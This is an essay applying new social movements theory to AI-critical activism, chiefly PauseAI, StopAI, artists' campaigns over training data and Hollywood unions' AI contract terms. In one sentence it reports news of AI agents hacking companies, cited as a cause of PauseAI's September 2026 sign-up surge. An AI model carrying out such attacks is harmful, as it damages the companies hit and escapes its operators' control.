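# New social movements theory and activism against AI

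## What does new social movements theory say, and what would count as a fit?

New social movements theory is a body of European sociology, most of it from the 1970s and 1980s, about protest in rich countries where manufacturing no longer dominates the economy. Its main theorists are the French sociologist Alain Touraine, his former student Alberto Melucci in Milan, and the German political sociologist Claus Offe. They argued that the labor movement had fought over industry's wealth and who should run it, while the peace, women's and ecology movements of their day fought mainly over culture, identity and the control of information. Sociologists call movements centered on a cultural dispute new social movements.

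AI-critical activism is organized public action to stop, slow, restrict or set conditions on the development or use of AI. It includes union fights over AI at work, artists' campaigns against programs that generate pictures and prose, and efforts by PauseAI and StopAI to halt the development of the most powerful systems. New social movements theory looks like a natural fit because a technology that produces text and images for a mass public is close to what Touraine and Melucci had in mind when they wrote about post-industrial power. However, the theory has serious critics, and sociologists do not appear to have published a test of how well it fits this activism.

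### The movements that did not match

For much of the twentieth century, sociologists who wrote about social movements had the labor movement in mind. Johnston, Laraña and Gusfield (1994), in *Identities, Grievances, and New Social Movements*, describe a pattern in which a group has a definite place in the economy, its interests follow from that place, and its members use an ideology to name the injustice and set out a program. Students, pacifists, feminists and ecologists did not fit this pattern. They were more likely to share youth, gender, sexuality or a profession than a position in production. They held a mixture of ideas that was neither neatly socialist nor neatly conservative, they kept their distance from the mass parties, and many of the changes they wanted concerned private life.

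Melucci (1985), in *The Symbolic Challenge of Contemporary Movements*, thought two older explanations of protest were inadequate. Some theorists attributed protest to economic crisis and social breakdown, which treated protesters as casualties and left out the conflict. Others, mainly Marxists, attributed it to a shared class condition but could not explain how people in that condition come to act together. Newer theories had each addressed only part of the problem. Structural theories such as Touraine's explained why a conflict might arise but not how people build a movement out of it. Resource mobilization theory, a rival approach that explains movements by their money, organization, allies and strategy, addressed how people build movements but neglected why the conflicts arise.

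### Touraine's formula

In *An Introduction to the Study of Social Movements*, Touraine (1985) began with social conflict, which needs at least two organized actors who value and want the same thing, the stake. Panics and fashions have no such stake, and neither do groups that only want others to recognize how distinctive they are. He then reserved the term "social movement" for conflicts over a society's main cultural patterns, meaning its model of knowledge, type of investment and ethical principles. He admitted that this was an "arbitrary semantic decision."

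Such a movement joins three elements: the identity of the actor (i), the opponent (o), and the stake, which is the cultural whole they fight over (t, for "totality"). In industrial society the actor was the workers, the opponent was management, and the stake was control of industry. They formed a movement because none of the three makes sense without the others. Somebody always runs industry and can impose a division of labor on the people who work there, so workers who fight management are also fighting about what industry should be. Touraine wrote the full combination as i-o-t. Ordinary political pressure links only two of the elements, and in the mere pursuit of interests, as among competitors in a market, none are linked.

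Touraine's account implies that the powerful side is also a movement, so Henry Ford was as much a movement leader as the union leader Samuel Gompers. It also implies that each type of society has only one central pair of opposed movements. Touraine called this his most controversial idea. His critics saw nothing in common among minority protest, feminism, unions and antiwar marches, just as a flat tire and an empty gas tank have nothing in common except that both stop a car. He replied that unions, socialist parties and cooperatives had also looked far apart in industrial society, and that this had not disproved the existence of a central conflict.

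Touraine argued that the programmed society, his preferred name for post-industrial society, replaces industry as the stake of social conflict. He defined it by "the technological production of symbolic goods" that shape how people picture human nature and the outside world. He listed four main components: research and development, information processing, biomedical science and techniques, and the mass media. Making electronic equipment did not qualify, because it is still industrial production. By the same reasoning, building a data center would belong to industrial society, while training a model that writes or draws would belong to the programmed society.

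Touraine's argument is circular. He identified new movements by their place in the programmed society, yet he also wrote that only new movements and new cultural values could justify talk of a new society. He offered the central cultural conflict as a hypothesis and said that he was not demonstrating it. The circularity matters for AI because the technology meets his definition of symbolic production whatever the protesters do. Evidence that a protest against AI is a new social movement therefore has to come from the protesters and their opponents, not from the nature of the technology.

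### Melucci's networks and codes

Melucci defined a social movement as collective action that rests on solidarity, carries on a conflict and breaks the limits of the system in which it takes place. Solidarity means that participants recognize one another as part of the same set of relationships. Conflict means that opposed actors fight for a resource that both value, which is close to Touraine's stake. The limits of a system are the range within which it can vary without changing its structure. Action that lacks one of these properties is something else, such as deviance, a regulated grievance or mass behavior. For example, a pay claim that a union pursues through agreed procedures involves solidarity and conflict but breaks no limit.

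Melucci put most of his effort into explaining how a "we" comes about, a question that earlier theorists had skipped. He used "collective identity" to mean a shared definition of the opportunities and constraints that people face when they act together. Participants construct and negotiate this definition through repeated dealings with one another, and never finish doing so. He thought that members produce whatever unity a movement has, often with difficulty, whereas talk of what "the movement" wants assumes a single mind.

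Melucci argued that conflict had moved to the codes that organize information and settle what counts as normal or rational. Information is only an "empty sign" to people who lack the key to it, and few people hold the key. Protesters who challenge a code ask who decides on it, and what goals society is pursuing and why, when officials and experts want to discuss only how to reach those goals. Melucci briefly mentioned artificial intelligence in the 1985 essay, describing research on it as an effort to shorten the lag between a computer's processing and a person's analysis of the results.

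Melucci's research on youth, women's, environmental and new religious groups around Milan led him to divide a movement's life into two phases. In latency, small groups live by different rules in everyday life and try out other ideas about time, nature or the sexes. People belong to several groups at once, take part for short periods, and pass news through bookshops, magazines and free radio stations. In visibility, the groups come out together on a particular issue, such as abortion or nuclear policy. Latency supplies solidarity and ideas for the public campaign, and the campaign brings recruits back into the network. Melucci even called the form of organization a goal in itself, because people who live without fixed leaders or permanent offices are already showing others that this is possible. His evidence came from one metropolitan area in one period, which is a narrow base for a claim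 about complex societies in general.

### Offe's old and new politics

Offe's 1985 essay starts from the bargain that European employers and organized workers reached after the Second World War. Levine summarizes Offe's account of it in *the New Social Movements of the seventies, eighties, and today*: unionized jobs would deliver prosperity, politics would deal with growth, distribution and security, and people could do as they liked with the rest of their lives. The new movements arose when people began to judge matters the bargain had left private, including childhood, marriage, religion and nature. Offe contrasts the two kinds of politics roughly as follows.

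| | Old politics | New politics |
|---|---|---|
| Issues | Growth, distribution, military and social security | Peace, environment, human rights, less alienating work |
| Values | Private consumption and material progress | Personal autonomy and identity, against central control |
| Organization | Large formal associations, interest bargaining, party competition | Informal groups with little hierarchy, protest |
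| Actors | Economic groups acting in their own interest | Groups acting on behalf of others, or of everyone |

The last row needs explanation, because Offe still thought that class mattered. He argued that the new movements drew their supporters from three social groups. The core was the new middle class of educated employees, many of whom worked in teaching, health, culture and public services. The other two were people outside the labor market or at its edge, such as students, homemakers, pensioners and the unemployed, and parts of the old middle class of farmers and small proprietors. As Levine explains the reasoning, organized workers had accepted conventional ways of life in exchange for prosperity, which left students, professionals and public employees to demand room for other ways of living. But they demanded things that would not benefit their class in particular, such as clean rivers.

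Offe also held that the new movements' demands are hard to bargain over. Activists state even their positive aims in negatives, with words such as "never," "stop" and "ban." They cannot negotiate because they have nothing to give in return for a concession. A union can offer to end a strike, but a peace group has nothing comparable to withhold from a government that wants missiles. Activists are also often unwilling to negotiate, because they consider their central concern too universal and urgent to compromise on. In a later version of the essay, *Challenging the boundaries of institutional politics*, Offe (1987) connected this to a wider change. Citizens were using protests, demonstrations and unofficial strikes more often, and they were bringing into politics matters that had counted as moral, such as abortion, or as economic, such as the humanization of work.

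### Where they disagree

Cox and Flesher Fominaya (2013), in *European social movements and social theory*, object to combining these accounts into one theory with a list of features, as textbooks often more or less do. They argue that the "NSM paradigm" is a later construction, and that Touraine, Melucci and the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, the usual trio, never formed a school. Their case is strong, and it also holds if Offe replaces Habermas.

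Touraine looked for one central conflict beneath many protests, though he conceded that only concrete research could settle how far those protests belong together. Melucci was more interested in the different things that happen within a single protest. The theorists also disagreed about class. Touraine still saw a ruling group and a popular opponent in every modern society, while Melucci held that the actors were no longer classes but temporary groups who bring a problem to light. Offe linked the movements to fairly specific social groups.

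They also disagree about politics. Melucci argued that when protesters challenge a dominant code, their mere existence upsets it, so success and failure are meaningless words for that side of their action. But he granted that movements cannot survive without some political representation. Offe thought the political outcome was open and depended on allies. According to Levine, Offe saw three possibilities: the new movements might join with socialist parties and unions, they might join with traditional conservatives, or the conservatives might combine with the socialist parties and unions to marginalize them.

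So whether AI-critical activism fits the theory can depend on which author one picks. Touraine could count an office of paid lobbyists as part of a movement if it contested the power of AI companies over public information, while Melucci would see it as much like old politics.

### Pichardo's verdict and Melucci's reply

People have doubted that these movements were new for as long as the label has existed. Cohen (1985) wrote that it remained unclear whether there was anything significantly new about them. Her essay opened the *Social Movements* issue of *Social Research*, which also published the 1985 essays by all three theorists. Pichardo (1997), in *New Social Movements*, was blunter, finding the central propositions "not defensible as a theory or a paradigm." He argued that writers had linked an apparent change in protest to the rise of a postmodern world, and that nobody had critically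 examined their concepts or their evidence.

LibreTexts' *New Social Movements* lists the usual objections. Critics say that people organized over non-material causes in the industrial era and still organize over material ones now. They also say that few traits belong to new movements alone, that older theories had already explained the differences that do exist, and that the theory leaves out right-wing movements. The critics have the stronger case on history. Even Johnston and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the approach, point to earlier temperance, suffrage and student movements, and Calhoun adds that the early labor movement looked partly "new".

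The complaint that new social movements theory ignored the right is only partly fair. Habermas's 1981 list of new movements in Germany included tax protest and religious fundamentalism, and Touraine wrote about nationalist and religious movements at some length. But Touraine classed defensive, communal movements as a "negative" form of conflict and kept the term "social movement" for something else. Readers may therefore suspect that sociologists gave the term to the movements they liked.

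Melucci had already answered critics of this kind in *Challenging codes* (1996), a year before Pichardo's review. He wrote that he had introduced "new social movements" as a temporary, relative term to mark some differences from class conflict, and had watched "with dismay" as others treated it as the name of a real entity. He thought defenders and critics both made the mistake of treating a movement as a single object and arguing over whether it was new. On this view, nobody can say how new the modern women's movement as a whole is compared with nineteenth-century feminism, and one can only separate its components and ask how new each is.

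For example, in his essay on the peace protests of the early 1980s, Melucci found left-wing parties looking for a political opportunity, fear of nuclear war, a moral utopianism that exists in every society, and a conflict, specific to information societies, over who controls decisions about human survival. Only this last element was new. In his 1996 book, he adds that researchers should first try ordinary explanations, such as a badly run organization or an excluded group that wants to be let in, and then see whether anything remains to explain.

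This is a good answer to anyone who compares whole movements, but Johnston and colleagues accept that the concept is an approach and not a verified theory, and such an approach is very hard to refute. If every protest is a mixture, a reader can find something new in all of them. Pichardo's complaint about evidence then applies in another form, and the only remedy is to decide beforehand what would count as a failure.

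### Five tests

None of the three theorists wrote a checklist, so the tests below are inferred from their texts with AI-critical activism in mind, and another reader might define them differently. One campaign can also pass some tests and fail others. Levine, for example, describes Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protest against economic inequality, as an Old Left agenda in the form of a new social movement. A score out of five would therefore mean little. The tests for stake and opponent deserve the most weight, because Touraine's definition depends on them.

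**Stake.** A campaign fits if its members and their opponents both want control over how knowledge, language and images are made, or over the codes that make a machine's output seem normal or rational. It does not fit if members would stop campaigning once they got a raise, a severance package or a royalty, because their dispute is then over how money is distributed. Fear alone is not enough either. Melucci treated fear of nuclear weapons as a sum of individual reactions, and fear of AI, even if well founded, resembles his new kind of conflict only when it comes with a claim about who should decide.

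**Opponent.** Management and workers belonged to the same industry, and management had power over it. AI companies could have the same relationship with their critics. It would count against a fit if activists named no opponent and saw a race that traps companies and the public alike, or if they saw the other side as simply evil or as an invading force. For Touraine, a struggle between good and evil leaves no common value to fight over.

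**Organization.** Latency would count toward a fit. It means small overlapping groups, part-time commitment, and some practice of a different life with or without AI between protests. A central office with staff and formal members that goes quiet between campaigns would count against a fit. This test should carry the least weight, partly because Diani, a sociologist who works on movement networks, is not persuaded that the type of conflict determines the form of an organization. Latency is also hard to see from outside, so a lack of press reports doesn't prove it is absent.

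**Type of demand.** A group's response to a partial offer is better evidence of fit than its name or language. The names PauseAI and StopAI could come from Offe's list of negatives, but Touraine pointed out that union negotiators also invoke basic rights they call nonnegotiable, so strong language does not separate new movements from old ones. If a group has something to trade, such as labor or a license to use its work, and signs an agreement that gives it part of what it asked for, that counts against a fit.

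**Social base.** On Offe's account, we would expect a movement to draw on educated employees in teaching, health, culture and public services, along with students and others at the edge of the labor market, and to make demands on behalf of people in general. It would count against a fit if a campaign's members came mostly from outside those groups, or if the campaign were full of graduates defending the income of their own occupation.

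## Are PauseAI and StopAI new social movements?

PauseAI and StopAI campaign against the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost everything. They fear that nobody could control it and that it might kill everyone. Both groups protest in the street. PauseAI forbids its members to break the law, whereas StopAI came out of a split over civil disobedience, and its members have blockaded OpenAI's offices.

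The closest precedent that new social movements theory has covered is the wave of protest against nuclear weapons in the early 1980s, which also concerned a technology that might end humanity. PauseAI is only partly a new social movement under Melucci's analysis of those protests. Its members dispute who may decide humanity's future, which is the kind of conflict Melucci considered new, but they mostly organize and act like a lobby. StopAI is harder to judge because much less is documented about it.

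### From two protesters to a federation

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023 on the online chat service Discord. Its central demand is a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, secured by a binding international treaty, according to da Rui and Fournes in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. Fournes is PauseAI's chief executive, and da Rui is deputy director of its British chapter. Miller (2026), the chapter's director, adds in *One year of PauseAI UK* that an international agency would determine when developers could safely build more powerful systems, and that any sufficiently large group of countries could veto the release of a superhuman system.

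The protests started small. In *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026), Miller says that only he and the organizer turned up to the first British one in 2023. By early 2025, the chapter's largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people. About 300 marched in London in February 2026, roughly half of them with another group. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that around 1,000 people attended a PauseAI rally on 21 November 2026, which the group called its largest to date. That figure is best treated as approximate because it comes from a brief item on a specialist news site that doesn't give the rally's location.

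Miller estimated that attendance in Britain had doubled about every seven months, though he told a commenter not to take the number seriously. At that rate, 300 marchers in February would have become about 700 by the rally. The rest of the turnout may be due to the tens of thousands of people who signed up within days in September 2026, after news stories about AI agents hacking companies and warnings of human extinction.

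Until late 2025, a leadership group of around twenty people set PauseAI's direction, with a different subset attending each meeting. As the organization grew, a small paid team under a chief executive and a board replaced them. PauseAI has national groups in more than 15 countries, and each chapter adopts a common charter and code of conduct. Chapters can add to PauseAI's shared positions but not contradict them, and the global organization can revoke a chapter's license to use the name. PauseAI US is a separate organization that cooperates with the others only informally.

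All this cost under $600,000 between 2023 and mid-2026. Da Rui and Fournes warned that the money would run out in October 2026 and estimated that bare survival would cost $300,000 a year. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) records a $200,000 grant from the institute in May, but it was for the American organization. The November rally suggests that PauseAI kept operating past October, though it is unclear who paid. Four days after the rally, *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) still described such groups as "very underfunded" compared with the rest of the AI safety field.

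### Four elements of a peace protest

Melucci refused to speak of a "peace movement." He thought decisions about nuclear weapons in Europe had given very different people an occasion to protest together. Some of his four elements fit PauseAI better than others.

One element was political opportunity, which drew in the Italian Communist Party and the remains of the West German new left. Melucci thought national party systems could explain almost all of this, but they explain little about PauseAI, which is nonpartisan and usually approaches politicians first. For example, its British chapter proposed a parliamentary debate on AI safety and drafted some of the speeches. A closer equivalent is the AI safety community. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how its members had long preferred to work inside companies and governments. Protest gives some of them another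 way to pursue policies they already wanted.

The surge of September 2026 looks like collective fear, which Melucci treated as a sum of individual reactions. It followed an Anthropic researcher's warning of a greater than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade, reported in IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026). Miller's model of growth is also close to Melucci's description. He imagines that the amount of evidence people need before they worry follows a bell curve, and he expects more people to reach their threshold as AI improves.

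But Miller adds that worry alone doesn't produce organization. Melucci similarly argued that fear of nuclear weapons could not account for the solidarity and organization he saw in the peace protests, which were nothing like a panic. In PauseAI's case, tens of thousands of people signed up in September and about 1,000 came to the rally in November. Fear may explain most of the sign-ups, but it doesn't explain why volunteers had been running chapters for years before their concerns became news.

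Melucci used "moral utopianism" to mean hopes for justice, truth and happiness. These hopes usually survive in small sects and theological circles, attached to no particular social group or practical project, until a large public cause gives them an outlet. PauseAI shows a trace of this. Miller writes of "universal, common-sense human values" and a historic cause, and he has compared the campaign with the abolition of slavery. But his chapter was also doing more detailed work than people with purely utopian hopes usually do. It was working on an amendment to a British cybersecurity bill that would create a way to report novel AI-enabled attacks to the government's AI Security Institute.

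### Who decides whether humanity survives?

Only Melucci's remaining element was new. He saw nuclear weapons as the extreme case of a society's power to act on itself, which had come to include the power to destroy itself. Because a nuclear war would kill everyone involved, governments fought over information instead. Deterrence, for instance, works by shaping what an opponent believes. He thought the survival of the species could no longer be left to military and technical specialists alone. The protesters were contesting who controls "the production of human existence."

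He found three claims in this conflict: that the problem was too large for a world of sovereign states and rival blocs, that choices determine a society's future rather than an unstoppable technical logic, and that a society's goals should be visible and open to negotiation.

PauseAI fits the claim about choice best. da Rui and Fournes call the belief that nobody can stop AI a self-fulfilling prophecy, because people who hold it never try, and one of their goals is to break it. This is a dispute over a code in Melucci's sense, since "it is inevitable" is a rule about which questions a reasonable person may ask. PauseAI may even be a better example than nuclear weapons, because Melucci thought nobody could return to a world without them, whereas PauseAI is trying to influence a decision before anyone has built the AI it fears.

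There is also some evidence of a conflict over visible ends. In August 2025, PauseAI UK published an open letter, signed by more than 60 British politicians, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. The *TIME* article about the letter established that the company had not let the AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. The institute got early access to Gemini 3 Pro a couple of months after the letter, though nobody has shown that the letter caused this. Still, Melucci thought protest could make hidden power visible by forcing institutions to justify themselves, and the letter did some of that.

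Melucci's claim about states fits PauseAI less well. He suggested that the fundamental message of the peace protests was perhaps the exhaustion of the nation-state system. PauseAI wants states to sign a treaty and an international agency to enforce it. That is a transnational answer, but it leaves the decision to governments and their experts, and most citizens would have about as little say in it as they do now.

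### Friends of friends

PauseAI at first seems to fit Melucci's account of latency, the quiet phase of a movement. Its volunteers are part-time. Miller counted about 20 in Britain who gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who would fairly reliably come to an event when asked. PauseAI also recruits through personal ties. da Rui and Fournes cite sociological research showing that people are more likely to join when someone they trust already has, and describe local groups as places where worrying about AI is normal.

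A separate march in San Francisco, Stop the AI Race, offers similar evidence. One of its speakers thought that virtually everyone there knew somebody else who was going, despite all the flyers and promotion. Most attendees had not come to earlier protests such as PauseAI's. This suggests a network that exists apart from any one organization and becomes visible when a suitable occasion arises, much like the groups Melucci studied around Milan.

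That network is probably the AI safety community, along with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. PauseAI finds some of its local leaders in Germany through these communities. PauseAI would then resemble the temporary organizations Melucci described, which provided money and technical help for public campaigns. But those organizations recognized the autonomy of the networks behind them, while PauseAI's chapters have to send important press requests to a communications director.

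A larger problem is that recruiting through friends doesn't show latency in Melucci's sense, since ordinary clubs do it too. Melucci's small groups were trying out a different way of living, while PauseAI's mostly learn how to write to politicians, hand out flyers and run events. PauseAI's groups don't appear to be trying out a different life, with or without AI, and their leaders would be uneasy if they did. Da Rui and Fournes list supporters who describe themselves in anti-technology terms as a warning sign in their table of ways the movement could fail.

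The same concern shapes PauseAI's collective identity. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on the post by da Rui and Fournes, estimated that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances around AI. The chapter still focuses on extinction when it talks to politicians and journalists. This disagreement is consistent with Melucci's account, but he expected members to negotiate whatever unity they have. In PauseAI, much of that unity comes from approved messaging and a license that headquarters can withdraw.

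### A lobby with placards?

These details support a simpler account, in which PauseAI is a pressure group, and its leaders more or less say so. They describe a member of the European Parliament who agreed with them but asked for more public support, and they see their job as supplying the voters. Protests show how many such voters there are and how much they care. The leaders call the pause itself "an instrument" and would give it up for a better way to prevent catastrophe. To explain why politicians would listen, they cite the sociologist Charles Tilly on worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. This reasoning is much closer to resource mobilization theory than to Melucci's idea of organization as a goal in itself.

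The post by PauseAI's leaders calls for some caution because it is an appeal to donors, who like to hear about efficiency. Melucci also warned against taking a movement's account of itself at face value. But PauseAI does have a board and a charter, and it has worked on legislation, all of which matches what its leaders say.

PauseAI's response to partial offers is mixed. Its British chapter refuses to water down the demand for a pause, as Offe would expect. But it also campaigns for a law that would make AI developers liable for harm, and it welcomed the support of Google DeepMind's critics in Parliament for a letter that asked for much less than a pause. Like the activists Offe describes, PauseAI has little to give in return for a concession, but it is trying to build a bloc of voters whom politicians would want to please.

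Touraine's definition raises a different difficulty. He held that a social conflict needs a defined social opponent, so a society's sense of being threatened is not enough. Extinction would threaten everyone, including the people who build AI. Da Rui and Fournes describe the race as a coordination problem for most of those in it, and they think some company leaders stay in only because they expect a worse outcome if they leave. PauseAI (2026) announced that the demand at the February march was for the heads of AI companies to publicly support a pause, which suggests that it sees them as potential supporters rather than opponents.

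PauseAI's defenders can fairly reply that the group does name an opponent and disputes its right to decide. da Rui and Fournes complain that AI companies are racing toward superintelligence "without democratic buy-in." They also single out companies and governments "prepared to gamble everyone's lives," which a treaty would have to bind against their will. Felix de Simone, an organizing director at PauseAI US, told Transformer that campaigners should not trust the industry, and objected to colleagues who see some AI companies as the good guys.

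A race to build superintelligence does not rule out a conflict between PauseAI and the companies. Factory owners could also say that competition forced them to keep wages low, but their workers still had an opponent. PauseAI and the companies have a shared stake, since both want control over whether and when anyone builds superintelligence. But the other half of the relationship Touraine describes is missing. Workers faced management from a definite position inside industry and could go on strike, while PauseAI speaks for humanity in general, which has no such position from which to strike.

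### Blockades, hunger strikes and a lockdown

The most confrontational activists against the companies mostly acted outside PauseAI. StopAI's blockades of OpenAI led to court cases. In 2025 a handful of people in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against the development of superintelligence, one of them outside Anthropic's offices. Michael Trazzi, who fasted outside Google DeepMind in London for a week, told Transformer that he had been frustrated by a small, brief PauseAI protest and wanted to do something harder to ignore. The strikers targeted the companies and did not call on governments to act, so their opponent was clearer than PauseAI's.

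In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat purportedly made by an activist whom reports described as a senior member of StopAI. Both StopAI and PauseAI condemned all violence. Blockades and hunger strikes are nonviolent, and one person's alleged threat is not evidence of what a group wants.

Even so, the episode bears on the warning in Melucci's essay that movements without political representation risk breaking up into isolated individuals or drifting into "marginal violence." Da Rui and Fournes similarly argue that if nobody organizes the public's concern about AI, people will express it in more diffuse or more hostile ways.

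The contrast between PauseAI and StopAI is weak evidence for this idea. PauseAI has supporters in several parliaments, while StopAI has no comparable record of access. But politicians are more willing to meet a group that forbids illegal acts, so PauseAI may have gained representation because it was already peaceful and lawful. One alleged threat is also too little evidence to decide the question. The existence of several rival groups doesn't confirm the warning either, because Melucci expected movements to consist of many small groups. People who act alone after losing patience with organized protest would be better evidence for it, and so far there are very few of them.

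The arrests of StopAI's members don't make it a newer kind of movement than PauseAI. A blockade can break the law without breaking the limits of the system in Melucci's sense. Ending the race for superintelligence might break those limits, but PauseAI demands that too. Civil disobedience is also an old tactic, which campaigners for women's suffrage used long before anyone wrote about post-industrial society.

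## Are artists' and unions' campaigns against generative AI new movements or labor disputes?

Artists and unions can bargain by withholding their work or refusing to license it, while PauseAI and Offe's new movements have nothing similar to trade. This suggests that campaigns against generative AI (programs that produce text, images, music or video) are mostly disputes over labor and property, and the campaigns' demands and contracts largely support that view. But Hollywood actors have also fought over whether a film role should go to a human at all, which higher pay would not settle.

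### Six kinds of conflict

Touraine's definition of a social movement is part of a wider classification of social conflicts, which he placed at three levels: organizations such as companies, political institutions, and a society's main cultural patterns. Conflicts at each level can be offensive or defensive. In an offensive conflict, people contest something with an opponent who also values it. In a defensive one, they identify with the values under threat and treat the opponent as an outsider or a traitor.

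| Level | Offensive | Defensive |
|---|---|---|
| Organization | Pursuit of collective interests | Reconstruction of an identity |
| Political institutions | Pressure to change the rules | Defense of status or privileges |
| Cultural patterns | Social movement | Creation of a new order |

Employees who want their pay to match their skill are pursuing interests, while an occupational group that resists displacement is defending an identity. Touraine classed many strikes "in sectors which are upset by new technologies" as defenses of identity.

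At the political level, people try to change the rules as well as their share of the rewards. In the defensive version, farmers or teachers stop arguing directly about their income and instead stress how much the country needs agriculture or education.

Touraine counts only the offensive conflict over cultural patterns as a social movement. Its defensive counterpart is the creation of a new order, pursued in its most extreme form by revolutionaries who want a community without internal conflict.

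Touraine also thought the lower conflicts were incomplete versions of the highest one. Before the First World War, for example, unions bargained over money while radicals around them hoped for a general strike. If every social conflict contains some trace of a social movement, as he believed, finding that trace in an artists' petition proves very little. Asking what the campaigners would accept in return for stopping is more informative.

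### Campaigns over training data

AI companies train their models on enormous numbers of existing works, often without asking. In October 2024 Ed Newton-Rex, a composer and former AI executive, published a one-sentence statement calling unlicensed training "a major, unjust threat to the livelihoods of the people behind those works." The Art Newspaper (2024) listed the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro, the actor Julianne Moore and all five members of Radiohead among the signatories at the launch. The total later reached nearly 50,000, according to Publishers Weekly's *Unethical AI training harms creators and society, argues AI pioneer*. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, helped collect signatures and also sought them from media companies.

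British musicians had a more definite target, a copyright exemption on which their government began consulting in December 2024. It would let AI companies train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. More than 1,000 musicians responded with *Is This What We Want?*, an album of recordings from empty studios and performance spaces. Richards, in *1,000 artists including Kate Bush and Damon Albarn join silent AI protest*, notes that its 12 track titles together read "The British government must not legalise music theft to benefit AI companies." The profits went to charity, but the grievance was economic. In Hot Press' *Kate Bush and Annie Lennox among 1000 UK musicians on silent album*, the organizers explain that the empty rooms represent the effect on "musicians' livelihoods."

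The government retreated but gave the musicians no new protection. In March 2026 Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said it "no longer has a preferred option." Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* lists the opt-out plan among four options still under consideration, along with a broader exemption for AI companies. Seven months later Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the parliamentary committee for culture and media, was still asking which minister was responsible. In her letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she also asked when the government would start its consultation on digital copies of performers, which had been planned for the summer. Meanwhile Australia was considering its own opt-out exemption, according to IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026).

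In the United States, the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of artists and media organizations, launched "Stealing Isn't Innovation" in January 2026. PetaPixel's *Hollywood Stars and Visual Artists Kickstart Anti-AI Campaign* (2026) counted more than 700 signatories, including Scarlett Johansson and R.E.M., and the number had passed 1,000 by March. The organizers bought full-page newspaper advertisements and called unlicensed training "un-American." In their announcement, which a musicians' union published in Allegro's *“Stealing Isn't Innovation” campaign launches* (2026), they warned of harm to American jobs and economic growth.

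This language fits the defensive side of Touraine's grid. The coalition defends its members' position by stressing their value to the nation, and "un-American" makes the AI companies sound like invaders. But the coalition also wants to do business with these companies, which fits poorly with that image. Complete Music Update's *Hundreds of US creators tell big tech* (2026) reports that the declaration's signatories noted that some technology firms already license their training material and asked the others to do the same. A supporter who answered critics in IPWatchdog's *A Response to Opposition of the ‘Stealing Isn't Innovation’ Campaign* (2026) likewise favored "partnerships and deals."

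The coalition's demand remains unresolved. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports that courts have issued mixed rulings and have not finally decided whether companies need permission.

### From the 2023 strikes to the 2026 contracts

Hollywood's writers and actors both went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. The writers returned to work after 148 days with a rule that AI is not a writer. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) says a studio therefore cannot give someone an AI-generated script and pay only for a rewrite, because that person counts as the first writer. Studios also cannot require writers to use AI. The guild only reserved the right to argue that training AI on scripts was already illegal, according to LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry*.

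The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won terms on digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a performer's voice or likeness. Its *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024) told members that their employer would own a replica but could not use it without their consent and, in most cases, further payment. The right to refuse was limited, because SAG-AFTRA conceded in answers to members' questions that a producer could decline to hire a performer who withheld consent.

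Both unions replaced these contracts in 2026 without another strike, and the new ones run into 2030. The writers kept their AI terms and added one. According to the guild's summary, a studio that licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system must notify the guild, which can then ask to discuss the license and any payment. The guild's leaders emphasized a projected $280 million in new money for its health fund much more.

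The actors obtained more. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists a minimum payment for replicas that a producer did not create and a consent requirement for dubbing a performance into another language in films starting in mid-2027 or later. Producers may not use a replica during a strike if its use requires consent and the performer could refuse to work. This term protects the union's ability to bargain, since a strike achieves little if producers can finish the film with copies of the strikers.

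Members approved both contracts by more than 90%, but far fewer voted than in 2023. Screen Daily reports that 4,738 writers voted, compared with about 9,000 after the 2023 strike, and that turnout among actors fell from 38% to 19%. People may vote less when there has been no strike. Still, the unions are large formal organizations whose members mobilize when a contract expires, which is how Offe described the old politics.

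Outside the arts, the campaign by hotel and casino workers in Las Vegas was more clearly a labor dispute. Their union threatened a strike in 2023 and won contracts that included severance pay and retraining for people who lose their jobs to new technology, including AI. Employers are still largely free to automate the work if they meet those terms. In Touraine's grid, the workers' campaign counts as the pursuit of interests, with some pressure on the rules.

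### A synthetic actor in Touraine's grid

Under the actors' 2026 contract, a studio that wants to cast a "synthetic," an AI-generated performer that is not a copy of any real person, must notify the union, bargain, and show that the synthetic would bring "significant additional value" to the production. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* explains that this value is judged against both a human actor and a digital replica of a union member. If the studio and union cannot agree, the union can take the case to an arbitrator.

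The actors are partly pursuing their own interests, because somebody would have been paid for the role. They are also defending their occupation against synthetic performers, which they see as intruders in their craft. The duty to notify and bargain is a form of political pressure because it changes the rules for casting decisions. The producers also accepted a principle "strongly favoring human performances," which protects actors' status as a group.

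The dispute reaches the cultural level over the phrase "significant additional value," which neither side has defined. A studio could measure value by ticket sales, while an actor might say that a performance has value because a person gave it. Both sides want to decide what counts as a good reason to replace a person on screen. Here the three elements of Touraine's formula do connect, because actors and studios need each other and are contesting what filmmaking should be.

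Actors' activism would be defensive at that level if they wanted machines kept out of cinema and treated producers who used machines as traitors. Their union settled for much less. Its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, told TheWrap that the rules would keep synthetics "the exception in our industry instead of the rule."

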